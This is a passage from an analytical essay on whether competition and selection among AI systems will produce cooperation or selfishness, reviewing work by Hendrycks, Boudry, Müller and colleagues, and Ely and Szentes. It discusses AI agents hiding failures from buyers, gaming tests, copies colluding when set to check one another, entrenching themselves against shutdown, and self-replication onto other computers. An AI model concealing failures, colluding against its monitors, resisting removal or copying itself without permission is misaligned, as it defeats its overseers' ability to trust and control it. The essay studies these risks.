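A million tokens cost $0.30 when 100 requests all go to one model, but $2.10 when the requests are split among ten models of equal size, each with a batch of ten. A customer who insists on an unusual model pays for the unused capacity in its batch.

However, the saving shrinks as batches grow. Going from 100 requests to 1,000 cuts the price by only 18 cents, and each user gets tokens at a quarter of the speed. At 1,000 requests a batch, 100 million agents could fill 100,000 batches, and in principle each batch could run a different model. The real number of models would be much lower, because frontier models are too big for one chip and need larger batches to run cheaply. But batching mainly raises costs for models with very few users, so it can't explain why there would be three large families of instances rather than three hundred.

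Better software also changes these costs. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) compares the total output of a chip with the speed each user gets when one DeepSeek model serves between 1 and 1,024 agents. The company, which sells such software, reports three times the peak output of vLLM, a common program for running models, on the same kind of chip. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times. Gains like these make both popular and obscure models cheaper to run.

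### How many families there would be

The claim that a few families will dominate the AI population is an inference from these costs, and the evidence for it is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Their share may grow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

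Epoch AI has also projected that about 30 notable models will exceed a fixed threshold of training compute by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Not all of these will be frontier models, because a fixed threshold gets easier to pass every year, but many jobs don't need a frontier model. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were no more than a year behind the frontier.

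Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, add families that no frontier company controls. But a popular open model can itself have millions of instances, owned by people who don't know one another. The most likely population is therefore a few very large families and many small ones, with many of the small ones derived from the same open models.

### Whether copies count as relatives

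In online debates, supporters of the argument say that AIs built from one model should cooperate better than people do, because each understands the text the others produce and a developer can give all of them the same improvement. They describe a fleet of millions of instances that handle ordinary work and send unusual or difficult cases to a central cluster. The cluster would train on those cases and send out small updates, keeping most instances within hours of the latest version. The proposal has some precedent, because developers already train large models by combining updates from thousands of chips that are slightly out of step with one another.

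Such closeness could matter a great deal under Hamilton's rule, by which selection favours helping when the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost. If the cost is 1, the benefit must exceed about 1.05 at a relatedness of 0.95, but 20 at a relatedness of 0.05. People share no weights with any AI, so this kind of kinship gives AIs no reason to help people, however well it works among copies.

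Large families do not guarantee high relatedness either. Suppose ten families are equally common. An agent that meets others at random meets its own family 10% of the time, which is exactly chance, so *r* is 0. If it works mostly inside one company's fleet and meets its own family 91% of the time, *r* is

(0.91 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.9.

Kin selection could therefore support cooperation inside a fleet and do nothing for the same agents in an open market.

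The way developers copy models supports cooperation inside the fleet better than the usual comparison with brothers and cousins does. Developers copy or retire a set of weights as a whole, so an instance that takes credit for another's work doesn't leave more copies of itself, just as a liver cell doesn't leave more descendants by starving its neighbour. If AI systems reproduced only in this way, selection would have little to act on below the level of the family.

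But people also copy instructions, so selection could change behaviour in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market even though every agent had the same weights. The agents still differed in the trait under selection, and Hamilton's rule depends on that trait.

The same problem arises without evolution. If two companies use the same model to negotiate a sale, one as buyer and the other as seller, the buyer's instance tries to lower the price and the seller's tries to raise it. The instances share a trained habit of following instructions, which here makes them opponents. They might reach a deal more quickly than unrelated models would, since each can predict how the other will read an offer, but they could also use that knowledge to bluff.

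### What counts as one AI

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks questions like whether AI systems cooperate by default are hard partly because people assume an AI is an individual in the way a person is. He compares AI systems with Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that share one root system. Each trunk is a separate tree, since felling one leaves the rest standing, but the grove is also a single organism. The word "AI" can similarly refer to one conversation, to the character a model presents across conversations, to the weights, or to a whole family of models, and these may have different goals, if they have any.

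Kulveit says that the assumption leads to two errors. People expect language models to have more stable goals than they do, since a model's behaviour depends heavily on its context. They also overlook ways copies could coordinate without communicating. A system that expects similarly trained systems to act in a certain way may treat that expectation as evidence about what it will do itself, and act accordingly.

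The one-round prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows how strong the evidence would have to be. Let *q* be the probability that a copy makes the same choice. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence about its copy expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, or

*q* > 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

Two instances with the same prompt might well pass that test, but a buyer's agent and a seller's agent might not. The calculation also assumes evidential decision theory, a disputed way of making decisions in which an agent prefers whichever act would be the best news. An agent that considers only what its choice *causes* would still defect, because its choice has no effect on the copy's.

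Habit could produce coordination more simply. A commenter on Kulveit's account suggests that a model which learns to divide big tasks among copies of itself may start to act as part of a larger agent, and may keep doing so when someone later assigns the copies to check one another. Kulveit makes a similar point with the example of a person who holds a toothpick in each hand and tries to make them fence. It is hard to produce a real fight because the person can too easily predict what each hand will do. Such cooperation among copies can harm the people who rely on them, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants AIs to supervise AIs.

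If a fleet behaved as one agent, its instances would have no separate interests, so there would be no social dilemma among them. The dilemmas would be between fleets, where relatedness is close to 0.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of data, complicates this argument. Each customer that fine-tunes a model produces a slightly different one, and the differences may include how readily it helps others. Defenders of the argument reply that developers can combine fine-tunes, as they already combine updates from different chips during training. That works when one owner wants one model, but two rival banks that fine-tune the same model on their private records would have good reasons not to combine the results.

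### Whether specialists would need one another

The rest of the argument does not depend on shared weights. If AIs that divide work use less computing than AIs that each do everything, competition should reward the ones that cooperate. Millidge expects minds that join a larger mind to specialise far more than people do. A person or a bacterium has to deal with whatever comes up, but a liver cell only has to do its job in the liver.

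Suppose a general model needs 100 units of computing for a job that three specialists could do with 20 each. The team saves computing if explaining the job and handing over results uses less than the 40-unit difference. Biologists have usually assumed a similar condition for cells. According to a summary in the journal eLife, cells should specialise in two products only when together they make more of both than generalists would. The summary adds that there has been little evidence for this, and that specialised cells must be able to trade with each other.

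Vendrov conjectures that organisms may have gained more from using an extra watt to communicate than from using it to think. One possible reason is that, for a given amount of computing and communication, decisions are better made near the edges of a network, where the information is. He adds that sending information without errors uses a lot of energy, but that seems to count against the conjecture, since it is a reason to send fewer messages.

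Recent progress in AI doesn't favour the conjecture either. Goldstein and Salib describe a dramatic change after OpenAI introduced its reasoning models o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers evidently found that more thinking by one model was worth paying for. The conjecture may still hold eventually, since at some point more thinking should add less than a second opinion would, but nobody has shown that AI systems usually reach that point.

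It is also unclear whether specialists outperform one large general model. One participant in the online debates argued that a model trained only on genetic sequences would predict them better than a model of the same size that had also learned computer code. Another doubted this and thought that researchers have long been too fond of small specialised systems. Developers have so far invested mostly in general models, which cost less to train than a set of specialists of equal quality and can handle tasks that span several fields. Many of these models also contain specialised sections that activate only for certain tokens, which provides some of the savings of specialisation without cooperation between agents.

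The case for specialists also conflicts with the case from shared weights, which would apply only weakly, if at all, to specialists with different weights. Spreading requests among them would lose some of the savings from batching. A company could avoid both problems by giving copies of one model different instructions, with one copy writing code and another testing it. Many companies already organise agents this way.

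A team of copies may involve little cooperation, in the sense of agents sacrificing their own interests for others, because a copy that merely carries out its part of a task has no interests to sacrifice. A buyer who cares about cost has good reason to prefer obedient copies, since agents that cooperate by choice may bargain or refuse. Efficiency may therefore favour obedience over cooperation, in which case whether people benefit depends on who gives the orders.

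Instructing AI systems to cooperate does not reliably make them do so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight language models that were told to cooperate and lost nothing by helping. Some models fell short because they were not competent enough, and clear rules for working together roughly doubled their performance. Others were competent but did not share, and small rewards for sharing largely fixed that. Yadav and colleagues conclude that more intelligence will not solve the problem by itself and that developers will have to design for cooperation, even when models lose nothing by helping.

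## The argument that natural selection favours selfish AIs

A buyer who picks cheap, obedient agents over independent ones exerts selection pressure. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects many rounds of such choices to end badly for people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that such selection may dominate AI development because competition weakens efforts to keep AI safe.

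In this argument, a system is "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so the genes behind this behaviour spread, although the lion knows nothing about genes. Similarly, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job is often selfish. So is an AI that is generous to other AIs but not to people, because helping similar systems spreads similar information. Selfish AIs could therefore cooperate very well with one another, and Hendrycks could accept much of what Millidge says about how AIs would treat one another and still expect people to lose out.

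### How competition could spread deception

Hendrycks expects companies to adapt AI models for profit and armed forces to adapt them for defence, which would give selection a variety of systems to act on. He thinks AI development easily meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, so the open question is how strong the selection will be. He expects strong selection if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if economic or international competition is intense. In his example, leaders at war might well accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they were certain to lose the war without them.

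The Price equation, on which he relies, shows why variation and competition matter. It describes how selection changes the average of a trait, and it makes no mention of genes. For a trait that a system either has or lacks, and that copies inherit faithfully, it reduces to

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*f*₁ − *f*₀)/*m*,

where *p* is the share of systems with the trait, *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the fitness of systems with and without it, and *m* is average fitness.

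In an invented example, an honest agent completes 80% of its jobs and reports the rest as failures. A concealing agent completes only 75% but hides half of its failures, so buyers see a success rate of 87.5%. If 10% of agents conceal at first, and buyers copy agents in proportion to the success they see, the share that conceals rises to 10.8% after one round and passes half after 25. Selection is slower when nearly all agents are alike, because *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that conceals, is then close to zero. Weaker competition also slows selection. If half of all contracts renewed automatically, the gap in fitness would fall from 7.5 points to 3.75.

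Hendrycks makes the same point without numbers. People can see an AI's results but not how it got them, so they will copy harmful methods along with effective ones unless they detect the harm. He compares this with Volkswagen, which installed software that cut its cars' emissions only during official tests. Punishment doesn't reliably remove such behaviour either. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations, but some aggressive people behave well whenever they might get caught, and an AI flexible enough to do the same would survive testing.

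Self-preservation could spread in a similar way, without the AIs having to want anything. If a company relies on an AI so much in its daily work that removing it would be disruptive, that AI will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off. An AI that gains influence and resources may also serve its owner better, and so win more customers.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and language models acquired abilities that their developers did not plan. Performance improved at each step while the systems became harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that competition favours selfish AIs,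 since nobody has shown that the later systems were more selfish than Deep Blue.

### Why the usual sources of cooperation may not protect people

Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would make AIs cooperate with people. He concludes that most of them could lead AIs to cooperate with each other but not with people.

Direct reciprocity requires each side to have something to offer. At the earlier cost of 1 and benefit of 3, the chance of another meeting had to exceed 1/3. If people can return a benefit of only 1.25, that chance has to exceed 0.8, and if they can return 1 or less, no chance is high enough. Hendrycks expects the benefit to shrink as AIs overtake people, and compares our position to that of ravens, with which humans rarely cooperate. AIs would still have plenty to offer one another, so he thinks reciprocity could well develop among them.

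He treats indirect reciprocity the same way, but his reasoning is less convincing here because the reward comes from third parties. An AI might treat people well because other AIs were watching and would refuse to deal with it if it didn't. But those AIs would need some reason to care how it treated people.

Kin selection could make matters worse for people. It would tend to make AIs favour their own kind, because they have far more in common with one another than with us. The paper states Hamilton's rule backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness, when relatedness has to exceed the ratio. The conclusion still holds, because relatedness between people and AIs is about zero.

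Group selection favours groups whose members help each other, but it also intensifies competition between groups. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack outsiders. A group of people and AIs would have to outperform a group of AIs alone, and it could do so only while the people contributed something the AIs lacked.

More intelligent AIs might instead reason their way to morality. For this to protect people, Hendrycks argues, reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for people when AIs apply them, and AIs must choose to act on them. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 51%. The second claim is less certain than it may seem, because an AI that set out to maximise the total pleasure in the world might decide that people used too much space and energy and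 replace them with AIs.

He has more hope for incentives, artificial consciences and institutions, though he thinks each can fail. Incentives can reward the wrong thing. In 1908, Parisians gave a dog a steak for saving a child from the Seine, and the dog began pushing children in to rescue them. An artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, would work only if the AI could not disable it. The institution he proposes is a "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs, helped by people, that restrains any AI seeking power. It would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against people.

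To prevent such collusion, Hendrycks suggests making AIs depend on people, somewhat as coral and the algae inside it depend on each other. But he expects selection to work against this dependence, because AIs could do more without it. Someone would have to build all these safeguards deliberately, so they are not evidence that cooperation emerges by default.

### Blind selection and domestication

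Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that we can infer much from this about whether AIs will be selfish. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which each dimension measures one respect in which a population can resemble a textbook case of natural selection. One is how accurately individuals copy themselves. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in an individual usually make small differences to its success. A third is how far success depends on the individual's own features instead of luck.

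Most animals and plants are close to the textbook cases of natural selection in this space. Empires are further away because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. So are most computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not vary. AI development is also some distance away, since developers make many changes on purpose and borrow from one another. Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process, above all by choosing what survives.

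They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which breeding also meets, but his evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals, where selection is blind. Domestication can have the opposite result, because owners often kill dogs that attack people or stop them from breeding. Human taste already explains a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, without the further claim that the dog's genes use the ears to manipulate people into copying them.

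Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. A company might refuse to breed selfish AIs, but its competitors could build them anyway and win its customers. People may also come to depend on a system so heavily that rejecting it is no longer practical, just as nobody can now switch off the internet and design a more secure one.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition does not always reward danger. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines, regulators set standards and courts make negligent companies pay. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

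These cases show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. They are poor evidence that safety arises by default, since much of it came from regulation and liability. Airline passengers also have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because their own lives are at risk. By contrast, a company that buys an AI agent to negotiate or advertise for it may never bear the harm the agent does to others.

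Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to understand than an aircraft. They compare AI developers with early plant breeders, who knew nothing about genes and sometimes found that a new variety of potato was poisonous. They think this ignorance makes accidents more likely but doesn't make selection blind. But people soon discover that a potato is poisonous, whereas they make more copies of an AI agent when its failures are well hidden.

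They argue that an AI would conceal selfish motives only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to the theory that AIs will scheme to get through training, but it does not apply to the agent in the earlier example, which leaves failures out of its reports from habit and needs no motive to do so.

Boudry and Friederich offer only conditional reassurance, because blind selection could return if AIs began copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. Someone might release such AIs by accident or deliberately set up a contest for survival, or it might happen in a way nobody has thought of. They do not think self-improvement alone would bring back blind selection, because AIs that designed their own successors would select with foresight. But that foresight would help people only if the AIs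 doing the selecting shared people's aims, so the outcome would still depend on alignment.

### How close AI is to escaping its breeders

Biologists took up the dispute in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They think people's success in controlling farm animals should not reassure us about controlling such systems. Breeders select cows for milk and sheep for wool, which does not make the animals much harder to control, but developers select AIs for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals.

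In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs now play far better than any human and are no harder to control than before. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence creates a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that can write code and use the internet has many more ways to evade control, even if its only aim in doing so is to finish a task.

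The two sides also interpret the same technology differently. In Tierra, a digital environment in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites. Müller and colleagues think that some current AI methods are moving towards this kind of open competition. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites the code of AI agents, including the code they use to improve themselves. Boudry points out that the agents reproduce according to their scores on programming tests that people chose, and he seems right that this is still breeding. But a test can favour traits its designers did not want, as when Pilgrim and colleagues penalised agents for every token and accuracy collapsed.

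Müller and colleagues object that no single breeder is in charge, because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. Boudry compares this with medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and animals for their own purposes. He thinks so many different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. This argument works if tastes differ, but if most buyers want low prices and flattering answers, thousands of separate choices will push in the same direction. Boudry himself complains that current AIs tell users what they want to hear, which he attributes to pressure from companies, regulators and consumers.

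Blind selection would need AIs that reproduce without permission. Müller and colleagues cite two studies of self-copying, though they acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. In the first, from 2025, AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit instruction to do so. In the second, from 2026, models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. For evolution to begin, the copies would also have to vary, survive at different rates and keep finding computers to run on for many generations. But the studies show that AIs can take the first step, which makes it harder to dismiss the danger as remote.

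In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that language models deceive anyone in their own interest. A moth benefits from deceptive wing markings because they help its genes spread. He argues that a language model in use has no such stake, because whether it deceives people doesn't affect its future copies. That seems too strong. Companies keep and imitate models that users like, so a model that often makes bad work look good may well leave more descendants. Boudry's better argument is that developers retrain models when they catch them deceiving, which selects against deception for as long as they catch it.

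Despite these doubts, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some AIs will probably escape human control eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But he acknowledges that early humans, who were much cleverer than their victims, drove several large animal species to extinction. He answers that escaped AIs would have to compete with well-behaved ones, so his optimism depends on people having aligned AIs and keeping them at least as capable as the escaped ones.

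### Who chooses which AIs to copy

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies developers, consumers and regulators as influences on which models people use, ban or copy. That is still broadly true in 2026. Developers decide which models to release and build on, customers decide which to buy, and people who download open weights decide which to modify. Boudry and Friederich therefore have the better account of who does the selecting. Under these conditions, a general drive for dominance in AIs would have to survive selection by people who mostly don't want it.

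Hendrycks gives the better account of what people can see when they select AIs. Customers see the price, the speed and the finished work. Developers can also run tests and examine a model's internals, which they only partly understand. The rare failures that worry Müller and colleagues are especially hard to detect. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing the fault, but at a million tasks a day, the model would cause about ten disasters daily. Boudry accepts that people will have to judge AIs by outward behaviour, and replies that animal breeders did so for millennia. The comparison is limited because breeders rarely had to judge millions of copies of the same animal.

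The concealing agent shows how much detection matters. If *h* is the share of its failures that stay hidden, buyers see a success rate of 75 + 25*h*. This exceeds the honest agent's 80 whenever *h* is above 0.2, so buyers would have to expose more than 80% of the hidden failures to stop concealment from spreading. Now suppose that each exposed failure also costs the agent as much business as three further failed jobs would. Its score becomes

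75 + 25*h* − 3 × 25(1 − *h*) = 100*h*,

and exposing just over 20% is enough. A market in which customers punish dishonesty severely could therefore keep agents fairly honest even if it caught only a minority of lies. That would count as default cooperation if the punishment came from lost customers, but not if it came from the courts.

There is some evidence of pressure in this direction. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has given AI companies strong incentives to improve alignment, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. But these scores also reflect deliberate training, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also score well.

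Who selects AIs may also change. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that AIs already do a substantial and growing share of the work of designing their successors, but predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which systems receive computing power. Even then, people could come to rely on AIs to tell them which successor is best, and their control would be only as good as that advice. Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, as well as the model itself. This seems sensible, because two deployments of the same model can differ greatly in how much they leave people to decide.

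### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Some evolutionary biologists have considered whether people and AI could stop competing by becoming a single unit of selection. Biologists call such a change a major evolutionary transition, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. In one, two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cells from which all animals and plants descend. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think humans and AI might one day combine in a comparable way, though the idea is still speculative. Their paper, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), argues that as the two become more dependent on each other, selection could begin to act on them together.

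Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes how natural selection could act on AIs. Parents would pass on their AI devices' algorithms to their children's devices. An AI that helped a family raise more children would then leave more copies of itself, and one that harmed the family would leave fewer. Selection would favour AIs that cooperated with their own families, although it might also favour those that did so at other families' expense.

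AI doesn't spread like this today. A developer can replace an assistant for millions of users at once, whether or not they have children, and a model's commercial life is far shorter than a human generation. Rainey suggests that social structures and cultural practices could impose the necessary pattern of inheritance from outside. The resulting cooperation would then come from human arrangements, not from market competition alone.

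*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a looser connection, in which the reproduction of AI lineages depends on how people respond to them. Selection in this model also shapes human behaviour and the resources that alignment depends on. This complicates the comparison with domestication, because the people doing the selecting change too. Hendrycks gives the example of people who rely on AI companions for company and may resist switching them off, even when the companions are becoming dangerous.

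## Whether market prices can hold back machines that favour their own kind

Hendrycks expects AIs to outcompete people. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a market that could go badly wrong even without that competition. Machines in its model only help firms produce things. The danger comes from self-promoting machines, which steer output towards making more of their own kind and away from goods people want. Whether market prices can stop them from spreading depends on how well buyers can tell machines apart.

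### An economy in which machines build machines

The economy has two inputs, hardware and electricity, and the supply of electricity is fixed at 1. Firms use *H* units of hardware and *E* units of electricity to produce *F*(*H*, *E*) units of output, which they can turn into new hardware or consumption goods. Doubling both inputs doubles output. Firms use *H* units of output to replace their hardware every period, so people consume *F*(*H*, *E*) − *H*.

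Take *F*(*H*, *E*) = 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*), which becomes 4*H*/(*H* + 1) when *E* is 1.

| Hardware | Output | Left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The efficient point is one unit of hardware, where output is 2 and people consume 1. Beyond that, each extra unit adds less output than its replacement uses up. At three units, gross output is 50% higher than at the efficient point, but replacement uses up all of it and leaves nothing for people to consume.

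This function simplifies the arithmetic but does not meet all the paper's assumptions. Ely and Szentes require the first small amount of hardware to be infinitely productive, whereas here it yields only four times its own size. This seems to matter little, because no function could meet both that requirement and their requirement that a single machine's output has a ceiling.

AI enters as the rule that divides output. Each firm runs one unit of hardware, and the firm decides how much electricity, *e*, to give it. The software decides what to make. It turns the first *h* units of output into new machines and the rest into goods, and it copies itself onto every machine it builds. If *f*(*e*) is the output of one machine, it makes

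min{*f*(*e*), *h*} copies of itself and *f*(*e*) − min{*f*(*e*), *h*} goods.

In the example, a machine at the efficient point gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output. With *h* = 1, it replaces itself and makes one unit of goods. With *h* = 1.5, it makes one and a half copies of itself and half a unit of goods.

Firms buy machines and electricity at market prices and sell what the machines produce. At the efficient point, goods and electricity each have a price of 1. A firm recovers the cost of its machine by selling the copy the machine makes. It also earns 1 from goods and pays 1 for electricity, so it breaks even.

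Ely and Szentes then borrow a test from evolutionary game theory. Suppose a copying error gives a different *h* to a few machines, too few to affect prices. A normal machine leaves exactly one successor. The economy is stable if no line of mutants grows faster than a line of normal machines.

### When buyers can read the software

If AI is perfectly transparent, buyers know the *h* of every machine and can pay a different price for each type. Ely and Szentes prove that every equilibrium is then efficient, and that some prices keep it stable. In their proof, machines with *h* above 1 have a price of 0 and all others sell for 1. The owner of a machine with *h* = 1.5 would pay 1 for electricity, earn 0.5 from goods, and get nothing for its copies. No other amount of electricity would make the machine profitable, so the owner unplugs it and its line dies out.

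But transparency doesn't guarantee these prices. If every machine sold for 1, the same owner would earn 0.5 from goods and 1.5 from copies, and pay 1 for the machine and 1 for electricity. The owner would break even and have no reason to unplug the machine, so the mutants would increase by half in each generation. The protective prices are also self-fulfilling, since a self-promoting machine is worthless only because nobody will pay for its copies. The proof shows that a transparent market can hold back such machines, but not how it would reach the prices needed to do so.

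### Why small deviations get past the market

At the other extreme, buyers cannot tell machines apart, so every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. Any machine with *h* above 1 then spreads.

Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies in between. Before buying a machine, everyone sees an estimate of how many machines its producer made, with a random error of at most *a* in either direction. A normal producer makes one, so any estimate between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a* could come from normal software. Because mutants are rare, buyers treat every machine with an estimate in that range as normal.

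Consider a mutant with *h* = 1 + *δ*. To be as hard on it as possible, suppose that buyers destroy all its offspring whenever the reading is too high. Its growth factor is then

(1 + *δ*) × *G*(*a* − *δ*),

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. When *δ* is close to zero, this is approximately 1 + *δ*(1 − *g*(*a*)), where *g*(*a*) measures how common errors are at the very edge of the range. Ely and Szentes assume that errors become rarer smoothly until they vanish at the edge, so *g*(*a*) is zero. The growth factor therefore rises above 1 for a small enough mutation.

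Suppose *a* is 0.1 and the probability density of errors falls linearly from its peak at zero to nothing at ±*a*. The chance of detecting a mutant is then *δ*²/(2*a*²).

| Extra copies, *δ* | Chance of exposure | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

The reproductive advantage is proportional to *δ*, while the penalty is proportional to *δ*². Halving the deviation halves the advantage but cuts the risk of exposure to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always gives a net advantage. Readings ten times as precise would reduce the largest deviation that can spread from about 2% to about 0.02%, but smaller deviations could still spread.

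Ely and Szentes conclude that, with any lack of transparency, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make nothing but machines. In the example, three machines share the electricity, and each uses its third of a unit to make exactly one copy, with nothing left for goods. Machines that make more goods cannot change this outcome. If they made only 0.9 copies each before turning to goods, their number would fall by 10% a generation, however much electricity their owners gave them. Even a machine with the efficient software would make one copy and no goods, because a third of a unit of electricity is only enough for the copy.

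*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that in a competitive market nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In this end state, people could all be better off with fewer machines.

### Assumptions a critic could reject

Several of the model's assumptions favour people, so a critic has to look elsewhere for weak points. Owners can always unplug a machine, and machines cannot fake their readings. Buyers also get the readings free and can price the trait that matters, unlike the customers in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, where a charge on tokens alone made accuracy collapse.

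The theorem depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a mutant with *δ* = 0.01 would have a 5% chance of exposure, and its growth factor would be 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96. The penalty, like the gain, would then be first order in *δ*, and the efficient outcome could be stable. So "any lack of transparency" is a little too strong. The theorem holds only if evidence of misbehaviour shrinks faster than the misbehaviour does. That seems plausible for many kinds of AI behaviour, but it's an empirical question.

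A bigger problem with using the theorem as a forecast is that it gives no time scale. With the smoother errors, the fastest-growing mutant gains about 0.5% a generation. Starting at one machine in a million, it would need about 2,800 generations to equal the normal machines in number, even if prices never reacted. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* defines an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting roughly three months to a year. At three months each, 2,800 generations would take 700 years. Software that copied itself daily would need less than eight years. A market with good monitoring might therefore be unstable in principle but safe for as long as anyone cares about.

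The assumption that machines always pass on their own software is probably the easiest to reject today. In the model, the mutant spreads because its software goes onto every machine it builds and people cannot rewrite it. But developers currently decide which weights go onto which chips. If buyers wiped each new machine and installed the standard software, the mutant would build extra hardware, but none of it would run the mutant's software.

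Even occasional resets would help. In the example, no mutant grows by more than about 0.5% a generation. Resetting a random 1% of machines each generation would turn even the fastest growth into a decline of about 0.5%, without anyone having to identify the mutants. Ordinary software updates may already have this effect, but they would lose it if AIs wrote the updates and passed on their own tendencies. The assumption that machines inherit these tendencies could therefore become more realistic as AIs take over building AIs.

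Buyers in the model also see only one reading for each machine and know nothing about its earlier ancestors. A 1% deviation is undetectable in a single reading, but averaging 400 independent readings would reduce the typical error to about 0.002, a fifth of the deviation. Records going back 400 generations could therefore reveal the fastest-growing mutant long before it became common, although smaller deviations would need longer records or readings from many related machines. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might erase or falsify their records. They cite a model in which such manipulation always destroys cooperation among long-lived players, though shorter-lived players can sometimes keep cooperating.

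Ely and Szentes also do not model how the economy would collapse. They hold prices fixed while mutants are rare and consider only equilibria in which all firms use the same software, which is enough to show that the efficient state cannot last. But as mutants became common, a reading near the top of the normal range would be evidence that a machine was a mutant, and its price should fall. The economy might then settle on a mixture of machines or go through cycles, with consumption lower than it could be but above zero.

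The model unrealistically assumes that people have no regulator, cannot recall a faulty product line, and do not breed machines for the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich would object most to the last assumption, since selection guided by people need not favour selfish traits. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering each agent to a person or company that is legally accountable for it, licensing agents for sensitive work, and new rules on liability. Such measures might well contain self-promoting machines, but they would not show that good behaviour emerges by default. Leaving regulation out makes the model more relevant to that narrower claim.

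The paper circulated in 2023, and the January 2024 version has the same abstract, so early replies probably still apply. Marginal Revolution's 2023 blog post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* suggests three changes to the model. The first is to drop constant returns to scale, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to reproduce. But the fixed supply of electricity already makes each extra machine less productive. In the example, machines still spread until there are three of them and no goods are left, so higher costs might just make the goods run out sooner.

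The post also proposes richer contracts between people and machines, since people's only strategy in the model is to destroy a mutant they detect. Such contracts would help with AIs that respond to rewards, but the machines in the model simply follow a rule, so rewards would not affect them. A buyer could still demand a warranty from the seller. The remaining suggestion is to let mutants grow at the expense of other kinds of machine instead of people. That could protect consumption if the machines used different inputs, but in the model every extra machine uses output that could have been goods.

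### Economic models that reach other results

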